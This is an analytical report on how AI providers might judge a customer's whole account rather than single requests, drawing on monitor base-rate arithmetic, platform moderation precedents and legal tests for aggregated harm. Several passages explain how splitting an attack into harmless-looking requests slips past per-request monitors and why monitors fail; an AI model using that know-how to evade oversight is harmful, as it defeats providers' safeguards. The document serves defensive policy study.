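The first series shows why account-level review can work. No single request in it is very suspicious, but 40 together are nearly conclusive. The provider might have to wait a long time for that evidence, though, since at 20 requests the account is still almost certainly harmless.

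Assuming the requests are independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A customer who has field reports translated is likely to want the place names extracted as well, whatever the reports are for, so the second request adds little evidence. If 12 related requests provide only as much evidence as 4 independent ones, the probability falls from 0.13% to about 0.005%. The result also depends on the assumed share of harmful accounts. If 1 account in 1,000 were harmful, 12 independent requests would give a probability of about 11%.

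The second series is the two-client example. Each request has a ratio of 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so after 40 requests the provider knows no more about the customer's purpose than it did before the first. The ratio rises above 1 only if the requests contain other clues to their purpose.

False positives cause the same difficulty on a larger scale. If 1 in 100,000 accounts is harmful, a million accounts would include 10 harmful ones. A monitor that wrongly flags 10% of harmless accounts would flag about 100,000 of them. Even if it also caught all 10 attackers, only about 1 flag in 10,000 would be correct. Checking every flag for ten minutes would take about ten people a year. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.001%.

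The 10% limit in the Oxford benchmark applies to each conversation, not each account, so a customer's risk of being flagged grows with use. If each harmless conversation independently had a 10% chance of being flagged, a customer with 20 of them would have an 88% chance of at least one flag. A provider that suspended accounts after a single flag would lose most of its regular customers.

High precision in a test offers little reassurance, because precision depends on the share of cases that are harmful. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 scores for this reason. If exactly half of Isak and Dressman's scenarios were attacks, Magnet's precision of about 95% corresponds to a false-positive rate of between 3 and 4%. Among a million accounts with 10 attackers, it would flag more than 30,000 harmless accounts and catch 7 or 8 attackers. *SITO* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a commercial service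 that screens text for harm. Even if 1% of the texts were harmful, a thousand times the share of attackers in the previous example, only 18 to 36% of the service's flags would be correct in the three categories where it had wrongly flagged anything.

Providers can reduce the number of cases people must review by screening in two stages, with a monitor that uses little compute first and a more careful one for whatever it flags. Suppose the first stage flags 10% of harmless accounts, the second wrongly flags 1% of those, and each catches 90% of the attackers it screens. Of the million accounts, about 100,000 would reach the second stage and about 1,000 would reach a person, including about 8 of the 10 attackers. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the cases that reach a person would be a real attack, but a small team could read them all.

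This calculation assumes that the two stages make different mistakes. A second model that reads the same six requests from the flood-relief agency would probably repeat the first one's error, and a person who saw only those requests might too.

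## What has content moderation learned about judging conduct rather than single posts?

Social platforms can remove a network of accounts even when none of its posts breaks a rule, if they can show that the accounts deceive people about who runs them. When people organise under their own names, platforms have rarely found a way to act without pointing to posts that break the rules. An AI provider could use the first approach against a customer who hides behind many accounts, but it is little help against one who works openly from a single account.

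### Facebook's rule against coordinated deception

In mid-2018, Facebook (2018) announced it had removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts for breaking its ban on "coordinated inauthentic behavior". The term was unfamiliar, so in December the company's head of cybersecurity policy recorded a video explaining what it meant and how it differed from fake news (Gleicher, 2018).

Gleicher (2019) explained the reasoning a year later in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, writing that most posts in manipulation campaigns are not provably false and would be acceptable if real supporters shared them. Facebook objected to the deception: hiding who ran a campaign, making it look more popular than it was, or evading enforcement. It therefore looked for groups of accounts and Pages that worked together to mislead people about who they were and what they were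 doing. If fake accounts were central to a domestic campaign, Facebook would remove every account directly involved, including the real ones.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since changed the definition. Under its current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, an operation qualifies if it is particularly sophisticated, depends on false identities, and uses adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic, whatever the content or ideology of its posts. Earlier versions also prohibited misleading people about an organisation's purpose or a post's popularity, but the current list of deceptions mentions only identity and origin. An AI provider would most like to know an operation's purpose, but Meta, even with years of practice, now bases its rule on identity, which is easier to prove.

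### Actors, behaviour and content

Camille François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) separates three things a platform or regulator might judge. Manipulative actors knowingly run covert campaigns, and investigators have to identify them. Deceptive behaviour means using techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts and paid engagement. Harmful content is in the posts themselves, where any reader can see it.

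One campaign can involve all three. In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 Pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines, citing only their behaviour. Later analysis also found hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians.

Facebook removed campaigns for their behaviour, but how much it removed depended on who ran them. Although Gleicher wrote that the company did not act on the basis of who was behind a campaign, the same update reserved the broadest penalties for foreign and government operations. In those cases, Facebook would remove everything connected with the people and organisations responsible.

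In the two-client example, the flood-relief agency and the group planning attacks match in content and behaviour. Only the actors differ, and François points out that actors are hard to identify because they try to hide.

François also warned that platforms hold far more evidence about actors and behaviour than anyone else, which makes their decisions hard to check. She asked how platforms would notify people who had broken a behaviour rule in good faith, and whether those people could appeal. A year later, *Hoodwinked* (2020), from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), still called Facebook's policy "somewhat cloaked in mystery".

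### How Meta identified Spamouflage

Meta's 2023 removal of a Chinese operation known as Spamouflage shows what evidence a platform can assemble. According to its *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023), the company took down 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 groups and 15 Instagram accounts. They mostly praised China and criticised the United States and critics of the Chinese government, which real users are free to do. The last column of the table gives a possible innocent explanation for each signal.

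| Signal | What Meta found | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Clusters of accounts posted in shifts on Beijing time, with breaks for lunch and supper | Office workers posting during their day |
| Shared infrastructure | Accounts run from places hundreds of miles apart used the same proxy servers, often in the United States | A commercial privacy service |
| False identity | Hundreds of accounts posted identical "personal" comments | Supporters copying a campaign's suggested text |
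| Common control | Operators appeared to receive internet access and instructions centrally, and some comments included what looked like serial numbers | An agency managing its clients' posts |

The innocent explanations are much less plausible when the signals occur together. Hundreds of strangers are unlikely to keep the same office hours, use the same proxies and describe the same personal experience in the same words. The operators also bought Pages from spammers and often left them unaltered, so one Page switched abruptly from lingerie advertisements in Chinese to posts in English about riots in Kazakhstan.

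Meta had been removing clusters of this activity as spam since 2019, but it connected them only after following up public reports of an off-platform campaign against a human-rights organisation. Meta's *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) describes this as the first time the company could tie the activity, which spanned more than 50 apps, to one operation.

Meta linked the network to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. It based that attribution on its own investigation, but Graphika, Google and the security company Mandiant had independently documented other parts of the operation. Meta also published a selection of the network's headlines so that researchers could look for more.

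Spamouflage was careless, but other operators leave fewer traces. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network that used proxies and clean devices to keep its accounts from appearing connected. Other operations hire freelancers in several countries, which makes it harder to show that one operator controls the accounts.

### When the people are real

In September 2021, Facebook extended its network removals to groups whose members mostly used their real identities. Gleicher (2021), in *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, called what these groups did "coordinated social harm" and argued that a network's combined activity could do far more harm than any single post or account. The first case was a network linked to Querdenken, a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions. Facebook removed accounts, Pages and groups and blocked the network's websites,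 but did not ban all Querdenken content.

This extension depended on rule violations, although it sounds like a rule about aggregate purpose. The definition requires members to organise to break Facebook's rules systematically, and Facebook had already taken repeated action against the network's posts for health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. The extension let Facebook penalise the group more heavily than it could have penalised the members' posts separately, but it did not let Facebook remove a group whose members had all obeyed the rules.

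Caution was warranted because real political movements also coordinate, repeat slogans and post at agreed times. Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019), in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, describe how hard it is to tell an orchestrated operation from the spontaneous behaviour of an online crowd. SpaceDaily reported that David Agranovich, a Facebook director, acknowledged the same problem at the launch, saying the company had to distinguish harmful networks from people who "organically come together to organize for social change". Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) objected that the removal had no legal basis beyond Facebook's own rules.

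### Strikes against an account

Platforms also judge conduct over time by counting strikes, which are marks against an account for breaking the rules. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, whether a removed post earns a strike depends on its severity, its context and when the user posted it. For most violations, Meta's *Restricting accounts* prescribes only a warning for the first strike, then longer restrictions for later ones. Under Meta's *Disabling accounts*, a user may get further 30-day posting bans or lose the account after five strikes. Meta can disable an account immediately for some violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation material.

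Facebook's penalty system has become more lenient. Meta's *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System* (2023) announced changes after advisers had asked for penalties that were more proportionate and did more to educate users. An outside expert quoted in the announcement welcomed the decision to require more strikes before a penalty.

Counting strikes works well against someone who repeatedly breaks the rules. It would miss both clients in the example, since six acceptable requests result in no strikes.

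Meta can also ban an account permanently before it has enough strikes for an automatic ban. In January 2026, it asked its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, to consider one such case. Tech Brew (2026) reported that the high-profile Instagram account had threatened and harassed a female journalist and posted anti-gay slurs against politicians. The Board upheld the ban but criticised the lack of a clear framework for such decisions (*Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*). Meta also had no option between a permanent ban and letting strikes accumulate, and the Board suggested that a long but temporary suspension might be fairer where there were mitigating factors.

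### Sharing signals between companies

Lantern, a programme run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, lets companies share information about child sexual exploitation. A company that finds a violation can share a signal, such as a web address, an account identifier or a hash (a digital fingerprint of a file). Other members check whether the signal matches anything on their own services. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 31 companies, including three financial institutions, had enrolled by the end of that year, and members shared 983,602 signals during the year.

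In the clearest example of this benefit, Meta investigated a suspected exploitation network after a police request and shared what it found. Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, used this information to identify 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. The Tech Coalition says it would have been difficult to connect these payments with child abuse without Meta's information. It may be impossible to tell what a payment or a translation is for without context.

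Lantern does not ban anyone automatically. Each company has to investigate and find a violation of its own rules before it acts, which reduces the risk that one company's mistake will spread to the others. The actions companies reported changed considerably between the two most recent years, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* and its successor.

| Reported action | 2024 | 2025 |
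|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

In one place, the 2025 report also gives a slightly lower figure for accounts, 31,485. The fall from 2024 doesn't necessarily mean Lantern became less effective, because companies report results voluntarily and are still changing how they count them. But the Tech Coalition also acknowledges that signals about accounts declined. They made up only 0.7% of the 2025 total.

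Lantern depends on broad agreement about what is harmful, and on somebody first finding a violation. The Tech Coalition plans a working group for companies that offer AI services, but the programme is limited to child sexual exploitation. If no provider had found anything wrong with the attackers' six requests, none would have a signal to share.

### Wrongful removals and appeals

Platforms have also mistaken documentation of violence for promotion of it. In 2017, YouTube took down thousands of videos documenting the war in Syria after it introduced software to detect extremist content. The same footage of a killing can be propaganda when an armed group posts it and evidence when a human-rights investigator does, so a classifier that judges only the footage will get some cases wrong. YouTube restored many of the videos, but investigators could not be sure of finding the rest.

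Judging networks has harmed bystanders in a different way. One of the Pages Facebook removed in July 2018 had set up an event for a protest in Washington against a far-right rally. Facebook took the event down, even though real activist groups had joined as co-hosts and meant to march. Under its current policy, Meta may remove the people behind a deceptive network while leaving uninvolved people and communities in place.

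Such mistakes led to demands for better procedures. The Santa Clara Principles, which civil-society groups and academics published in 2018, asked platforms to publish the number of posts and accounts they removed, tell affected users why, and offer a timely appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act later made similar duties law. Platforms must give reasons for their decisions and handle complaints without relying solely on automation, and users can take a dispute to an independent body.

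In its 2026 ruling, the Oversight Board also criticised a lack of human oversight in appeals, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. The Board wanted users to be able to explain themselves in writing, and to see their violations and AI's role in moderating their posts. Meta said it would review the recommendations.

*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimates that about one in ten of Meta's removals was a mistake, or less than one in 1,000 of all the posts on its platforms. The second figure is so low mainly because Meta leaves most posts alone. Both figures cover individual pieces of content, so they don't show how often Meta is wrong about a network. Judging a network requires more inference than judging a single post.

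### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Meta cut back its content moderation in 2025. EMARKETER's *Meta’s Oversight Board probes fairness in account shutdowns* lists the end of fact-checking among the changes, and Meta says it now focuses on illegal activity and severe violations. Meta also reports less often on the networks it removes. Its list of threat reports shows quarterly editions until May 2025 and half-yearly ones by 2026.

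Meta continued its network removals, though. In its August 2026 report, which covers operations from Russia, Iran, Israel and elsewhere, Meta says that every deceptive network it describes used generative AI in some form. It found them through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, which AI-written posts do little to hide. It also acted against about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to use later. Most had posted nothing, so there was almost no content to review.

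Removal was often temporary. The Russian operation Doppelganger stopped for more than a month in early 2026, then returned with posts aimed at Hungary before its election. AI providers have also had banned customers come back.

Meta has also begun to judge repeated conduct on its AI assistant. It allows educational and defensive questions about hacking but may act against people who persistently try to obtain prohibited output. Nearly 92% of the prompts its classifier flagged over about a month involved developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. This is useful evidence about people who ask openly but weak evidence about people who split an attack into harmless-looking requests, because the classifier would probably not have flagged those requests.

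### How well the comparison holds for AI providers

Moderators mostly judge public posts, and much of the harm happens on the platform. When a Spamouflage account posted an invented personal experience, Meta could see the deception itself. An AI provider, by contrast, reads private working material, and the harm happens later, outside the provider's service.

Outsiders can also help when posts are public. Researchers could search the web for Spamouflage's misspelled headlines, but they cannot search an AI provider's logs for matching requests. The provider has an advantage over a social platform, however, because it may see drafts and internal reports that customers would never publish, such as the Moscow procurement manager's briefings.

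Signs of coordination are weaker evidence of abuse in AI traffic than on social media. An ordinary business may send thousands of requests during office hours, from shared servers, using identical templates, and under one manager's direction. These patterns helped to expose Spamouflage because its accounts pretended to belong to unconnected people, which a company's employees don't do when they use its AI system.

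Deception about identity, where it exists, is therefore the most useful signal to carry over from content moderation, and AI policies against using multiple accounts to evade safeguards address similar conduct. But the attackers in the two-client example don't need false identities. Querdenken is a closer precedent for them than Spamouflage, and in that case Facebook relied on posts that had already broken its rules.

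A mistaken decision would also be harder to correct. When a social media user appeals, the reviewer can read the post. The flood-relief agency would have to show what it did with its briefing, perhaps by disclosing confidential information about the people it was helping. Even a successful appeal might come after the flood was over.

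## How does the law treat acts that are harmless alone and harmful together?

The law sometimes treats acts that are harmless alone as unlawful together, but the judgment nearly always depends on more than the acts themselves. It may depend on why somebody split a payment, what a collection of facts reveals, what a supplier knew about a customer, or how closely a piece of work was tied to a particular attack. These tests come from six bodies of law, five American and one international. Only the international one has a rule on when analysing intelligence counts as part of an attack.

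### Splitting cash deposits

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Someone with $27,000 in cash could avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000, each legal on its own. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bars anyone from "structuring" transactions this way, or helping someone else to, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

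Splitting up deposits to avoid a report is a crime, even if the money was earned honestly. The offence depends entirely on purpose, so a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday because that is what the till holds has done nothing wrong. Treasury regulations extend the ban to deposits on different days and at different banks.

In the leading case, Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), a gambler who owed a Reno casino $160,000 tried to pay $100,000 of it in cash. After staff told him the casino would have to report the payment, he went to several banks and bought a cashier's check for less than $10,000 at each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction 5–4 because the government had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the customer knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it.

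Even that can be hard to infer from a pattern of deposits, since a business may keep deposits small because its insurance covers only $10,000 in cash. The tax authorities seized money from such businesses, often without charging anyone with a crime. In 2019, Congress limited these seizures to money that came from an illegal source or that somebody had structured to conceal another crime.

Banks have a much easier task than prosecutors. A bank must add up a customer's cash deposits for the day if it knows they belong together, and it must file a confidential report if it suspects structuring. It doesn't have to prove what the customer intended, because government investigators can demand records from other banks and question witnesses.

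A ban on splitting AI requests to evade safeguards would resemble the structuring law. Like providers' existing rules on multiple accounts, it would miss attackers who work openly from one account. It would also be harder to enforce than the structuring law. The $10,000 threshold is public, so a run of deposits just below it is suspicious, but no AI provider publishes a comparable number.

### Facts that become sensitive together

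Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, lets US officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals an association or relationship that itself qualifies for classification and that the separate facts don't already reveal. For example, the delivery dates of fuel, food and medical supplies to a base might be harmless separately but together show when an operation will begin. The test concerns only what the whole reveals, so it doesn't matter who put the facts together or why.

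Courts have accepted similar reasoning when agencies withhold documents. In CIA v. Sims (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions that took part in its Cold War experiments on controlling behaviour. The decision rested on a law protecting intelligence sources, not on the classification rules, but the justices reasoned that a foreign intelligence service could piece together details that look trivial separately. Outsiders have difficulty challenging such a claim because almost any fact could be revealing when combined with others, and they usually can't see the other facts.

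The executive order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. In United States v. Progressive (1979), the government went further and tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer said the information came from public sources and interviews, but the government argued that public facts could become dangerous once somebody collected and synthesised them. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article under the Atomic Energy Act. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar material.

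An AI provider could likewise ask whether a finished briefing reveals something important that the field reports did not. For both clients in the example it does, because nobody could see from the separate reports which site mattered most. The provider can therefore use the compilation test to identify a sensitive product, but not to decide which client should have it.

The mosaic theory applies the same idea to surveillance. In United States v. Maynard (2010), police used a GPS device to follow a Washington nightclub owner's car around the clock for 28 days. Anyone may watch a car on a public road, but the appeals court held that the tracking was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires a warrant, because a month of movements reveals habits and relationships that no passer-by could observe. The Supreme Court upheld the result in United States v. Jones (2012), but on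 the narrower ground that attaching the device was a physical intrusion. Five justices also expressed concern about long-term tracking.

Carpenter v. United States (2018) concerned 12,898 location points that a robbery suspect's phone company had recorded over 127 days. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It did not adopt the mosaic theory by name, and it left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

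The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected in 2012 that courts would struggle to decide how long surveillance must last and which methods to count together. A step that was lawful when the police took it might also become part of an unlawful search because of what they did later. A usage policy that judges requests together has the same problem, since a customer's sixth request could turn the first five into a violation.

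The mosaic theory is a limit on investigators, so it is more useful as a warning about account-level review than as a rule for customers. The Fourth Amendment doesn't normally bind a private company acting on its own initiative. But a provider that reads a year of a customer's requests learns far more about that person than one that reads a single request.

### What an exporter has to notice

US exporters may need a licence to sell even an ordinary product if they know that the buyer will use it for a prohibited purpose, such as making missiles or chemical weapons. Under the regulations, knowing includes being aware that such use is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a seller disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

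The Commerce Department publishes a list of red flags. They include a customer who won't explain what the product is for, one who turns down routine installation or training, and one whose business doesn't fit the order, such as a small bakery that wants sophisticated equipment. If there are no red flags, a seller can generally rely on what the customer says. If there is one, the seller has to look into it and, if doubts remain, must either turn down the sale or consult the department.

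Similar rules restrict sales to listed organisations. In 2025, the chip-design software company Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. The university was on a US restricted list and had bought the tools under another name. According to the Justice Department, Cadence employees knew that both names belonged to the same customer.

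But a careful buyer can avoid raising red flags, and a seller has little control over a product after delivery. The regulations also exclude most published information, so a summary of news reports would rarely count as a controlled export. A separate rule, closer to the two-client example, requires Americans to get a licence to provide services that they know may assist military intelligence agencies of certain countries, including China and Russia, even if no controlled product is involved. That rule could apply to work such as the directed-energy briefings in Anthropic's report, but only if the provider knew whom they were for.

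### Helping with someone else's wrongdoing

Clerical work can make a person liable for a killing. In Halberstam v. Welch (1983), a burglar's partner had kept his accounts, typed letters and handled the paperwork for selling stolen goods. She wasn't there when he killed a doctor during a break-in, and she didn't know that he planned to kill anyone, but a federal appeals court held her liable for damages. The court reasoned that she knew in general terms that she had a role in an illegal enterprise, that she had knowingly given it substantial help over about five years, and that violence was a foreseeable result of burglary.

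The Supreme Court used this case as its guide in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms, recommended its posts to users and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious, culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else, and that service had no particular connection to this attack. The justices left open the possibility that a supplier could be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold something especially dangerous to a terrorist group.

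Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025) applied similar reasoning to gun makers. Mexico alleged that the companies kept supplying dealers they knew were selling guns to traffickers. The Court, again unanimous, held that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the companies had helped with, and that failing to impose stricter controls on dealers wasn't enough. The Court contrasted this with Direct Sales v. United States (1943), in which a drug company had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his practice could have needed. The quantities showed that the company must have known about the illegal trade, and its discounts and sales tactics showed that it wanted to profit from it.

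An AI system that writes a briefing on request does more for a customer than a platform that hosts posts, so a court might find its help more substantial. But under these two decisions, a provider would probably not be liable just for knowing in general that some customers are dangerous. It would need to know about a particular wrong, or at least about its own part in an illegal enterprise.

Under this standard, a provider may be safer if it never investigates its customers, because an investigation may give it the knowledge that makes it liable. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which limits this advantage, but they don't generally require suppliers to monitor everyone. The decisions address only when a supplier is liable for harm that someone else causes, and a company can refuse a customer on much weaker evidence than liability requires.

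### When intelligence work counts as fighting

Under international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, armies may not target civilians except while those civilians are participating directly in hostilities. The treaties don't define direct participation. After about five years of discussions with legal and military experts, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published its own interpretation in 2009. Schmitt (2020), in *International humanitarian law and the targeting of non-state intelligence personnel and objects*, explains that the experts could not agree on key issues, so the interpretation is the ICRC's alone. The interpretation isn't binding, but courts and military manuals have cited it.

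According to the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, an act must meet three conditions:

1. Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects protected from attack.
2. Direct causation: the act is likely to cause this harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
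3. Belligerent nexus: the act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

The second condition determines how the law treats most intelligence work. Under the ICRC's basic rule, the act must cause harm in "one causal step". Planting a roadside bomb meets this test, but assembling one in a workshop doesn't, even if every later event follows from it.

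On its own, this rule would excuse most of the people involved in a modern strike. In the ICRC's example of a drone attack, some specialists fly the aircraft, others mark the target, collect data, control the missiles or relay orders, and a commander oversees them. Few of them directly cause harm through their own work alone. The ICRC still counts all of them as direct participants, because each does an integral part of a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation". It also gives two examples that matter for AI: identifying and marking targets, and analysing tactical intelligence and sending it to attacking forces.

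An act can count as taking a direct part in hostilities without being indispensable. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the others could have managed alone, while workers in an ammunition factory do not, although the army couldn't fight without them. Time and distance are not decisive either. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for tomorrow's mission counts even if the crew will choose the target in flight, but moving the same bombs to a storehouse for some future use does not. Gathering intelligence likewise counts if the aim is to carry out a specific hostile act, but not if it only builds a general ability to fight.

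Courts have drawn similar but not identical lines. Schmitt (2010) quotes two rulings on intelligence work, one by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (Strugar, 2008) and one by Israel's Supreme Court (Targeted Killings, 2006).

| Intelligence work | Direct part in hostilities? | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing tactical intelligence and sending it to attacking forces | Yes | ICRC |
| Collecting non-tactical intelligence for an armed group | No | ICRC |
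| Sending military information to one side for immediate use | Yes | Strugar |
| Gathering and sending military information in general | No | Strugar |
| Collecting intelligence on the army, whether or not it concerns the hostilities | Yes | Targeted Killings |
| General strategic analysis | No | Targeted Killings |

A civilian who collects information about an army's barracks for no particular operation might therefore be protected under the first ruling but not the second. Even the first ruling is not entirely clear, because the tribunal also listed "intelligence agents" working for military forces as direct participants.

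In the two-client example, suppose the group planning attacks is a party to an armed conflict. If it orders a ranked list of sites for tomorrow's raid, the analysis is probably an integral part of that raid. If it keeps the same list for possible later use, the analysis only builds capacity. The flood-relief agency's list meets none of the conditions. All three lists could be identical, so the difference lies in their connection to an operation and that operation's purpose.

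The ICRC judges this purpose by the design of the act or operation, not by each participant's motives. Someone forced to help can therefore still count as a participant. The ICRC makes an exception for people who are totally unaware of their role, such as a driver who doesn't know the vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb. A freelance translator who believes the attackers are a news agency is in much the same position, as is an AI provider that doesn't know what a briefing is for.

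The comparison is limited because the guidance covers whom an army may attack, not who has done something wrong. Humanitarian law doesn't forbid adult civilians to take part in hostilities, although they can be prosecuted for it under national law. Humanitarian law also applies only during armed conflict, so the same plan to bomb a bridge in peacetime falls under ordinary criminal law.

### Objections that the Red Cross test is too narrow

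Schmitt, a specialist in military law who took part in the expert meetings, argued in 2010 that "one causal step" can't be taken literally. Everyone agrees that gathering tactical intelligence on the battlefield is direct participation, yet that intelligence may have to be combined with other reports, analysed and sent to the troops before it has any effect. He would drop the causal-step rule, keep only the "integral part" test and extend it to people acting alone. Someone assembling roadside bombs for use nearby and soon would then count as participating directly, but a worker in a distant ammunition factory still would not. The experts disagreed about the bomb-maker, and nearly all those with military experience agreed with Schmitt.

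He also objected that the ICRC counts harm to the enemy but not benefit to one's own side. A civilian who repairs a damaged runway so that aircraft can take off helps an army considerably, but it may be hard to identify a particular harm the repair caused. The same is true of an analyst who speeds up an army's planning without choosing targets. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, similarly argues that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight and essentially limits direct participation to work resembling that of combat troops.

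Schmitt's 2020 article focused on how long a civilian remains a participant. Under the ICRC's interpretation, a civilian who takes part repeatedly regains protection between acts, which critics call the "revolving door". Schmitt pointed out that intelligence works as a cycle, with the same people collecting and reporting at intervals. Because they usually work in secret, their opponents seldom catch them in the act. He would treat repeated acts as one continuous course of conduct, although he admitted there is no clear test for how close together they must be.

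The ICRC answers that soldiers can't reliably tell whether someone who is doing nothing hostile now has done so repeatedly and intends to do it again. Acting on such guesses would lead to mistaken attacks on civilians. AI providers face the same choice between judging each request and judging a customer's whole history, but they have better records. A provider can look up what an account did last month, though it still has to guess what the customer intends next.

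### Objections that it is too wide

Other critics worry about the first condition, under which almost any adverse effect on military operations, however small, is enough. Some of the ICRC's own experts thought this was vague enough to encourage the killing of civilians without any military need. In a later report produced with the ICRC, the Geneva Academy (2025) notes that many kinds of civilian cyber activity could meet such a low threshold. Experts it consulted asked whether the threshold needed clarifying.

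An observer can easily misread an innocent act. In the report's discussion of mobile phones, a civilian who photographs soldiers may be warning relatives or collecting evidence of a crime. Even if the picture reaches the other army, it is hard to find out whether anyone needed it or used it for targeting. The Geneva Academy therefore stresses the presumption that civilians are not taking part in hostilities, and says that merely installing an app for reporting troop movements is not enough to rebut it. Schmitt would treat doubtful cases as participation, arguing that civilians who come close to the line have chosen to bear the risk.

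The disagreement became less theoretical on 31 March 2026, when Iran's Revolutionary Guard declared 18 American technology companies "legitimate targets". Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026) applies the ICRC's conditions to one of them, Palantir, whose software helps the US military find targets. It concludes that most Palantir employees remain protected, including those who build its general AI infrastructure. But an engineer who helps operate the targeting software in an ongoing campaign may lose protection, even without knowing which strikes will follow.

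That conclusion extends "a specific operation" from a single raid to a whole campaign. This fits modern targeting software, since one system may support hundreds of strikes. But it also weakens the distinction between tactical and strategic work, because much of an army's analysis contributes to some campaign. Völkerrechtsblog itself warns against going further and considering only how important a person's contribution is, because an attacker could then claim that any expert at a useful company was a target. It cites Nils Melzer, who led the ICRC's work on the guidance, on the danger of "error, arbitrariness and abuse".

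The objections carry less weight for an AI company than for an army. Civilians die if an army reads the test too broadly, whereas a provider that does so denies an honest customer a service. That can be serious for a relief agency in a flood, but it is usually reversible. Schmitt's version, which requires only that the work be an integral part of the harmful operation, is therefore easier to defend as a reason for refusing a request than for attacking a person. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* already encourages technology companies to assess how their products might be used in armed conflict.

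### Which tests a company could apply

The six tests differ most in whose state of mind they examine.

| Body of law | What somebody must show | Whose knowledge or purpose matters | How close the act must be to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring | The customer split transactions to evade a report | The customer's | No further harm is necessary |
| Compilation | The whole reveals a secret that the parts do not | Nobody's | Disclosure could be expected to damage national security |
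| Mosaic theory | Prolonged collection reveals the pattern of someone's life | Nobody's | The collection is itself the intrusion |
| Export controls | The seller knew of a prohibited end use, or avoided finding out | The seller's | The use may come long after the sale |
| Aiding and abetting | The helper knowingly gave substantial help with a wrong | The helper's | The help must be connected to a wrong that took place |
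| Direct participation | The act was integral to an operation designed to harm one side | Usually nobody's, unless the person was totally unaware | One causal step, or an integral part of a specific operation |

Export controls are the easiest for an AI company to imitate, because officials wrote them for businesses. Without needing a subpoena, a seller looks at the order and the customer, asks about anything that doesn't fit, and turns down the sale if the answers are unsatisfactory. If an AI provider asked similar questions, the flood-relief agency could name the region, its director and the organisations it works with. The attackers could invent similar details, so the provider would have to check them with somebody else, as an exporter may do when a buyer's story seems doubtful.

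A company could also apply the compilation test to its own outputs, at least for obvious cases such as a file that combines a person's address, routine and political views. The test would be less reliable for military information, since only the government knows which harmless-looking facts would reveal a secret when combined. A company would not need to investigate anything to apply the mosaic theory as a limit on how much of a customer's history its reviewers read.

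An AI provider can link accounts, notice fragments that fit together and act on suspicion, as a bank does with structuring. It can't do the prosecutor's job of proving why a customer split the work. That might require messages between the people involved or records from other providers, which it can't compel anyone to hand over. Aiding and abetting presents a similar problem. The provider knows what it was told and what help it gave, but a court or the police would have to establish what crime followed and whether the help contributed to it.

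The rule on direct participation requires deciding whether a briefing forms part of a particular operation. That is the most useful question about a briefing and the hardest for a company to answer. Armies make mistakes about it even with informants, intercepted messages and surveillance aircraft. A provider would seldom know that a raid was planned unless the customer mentioned it, as the Moscow procurement manager and others did with their own plans. A military customer's contract, however, may describe the operations that the AI system is meant to support.

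## What happens when a military customer uses AI for steps before a strike?

The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have described for the US military let staff use AI to find, sort and rank possible targets, as long as a person decides whether to strike. Analysts who split this work into small tasks are therefore usually not evading any rule, since the supplier knows who the customer is and the contract permits intelligence work. They would be evading the rules if they used permitted searches to build something the contract prohibits, such as a surveillance programme aimed at the country's own citizens.

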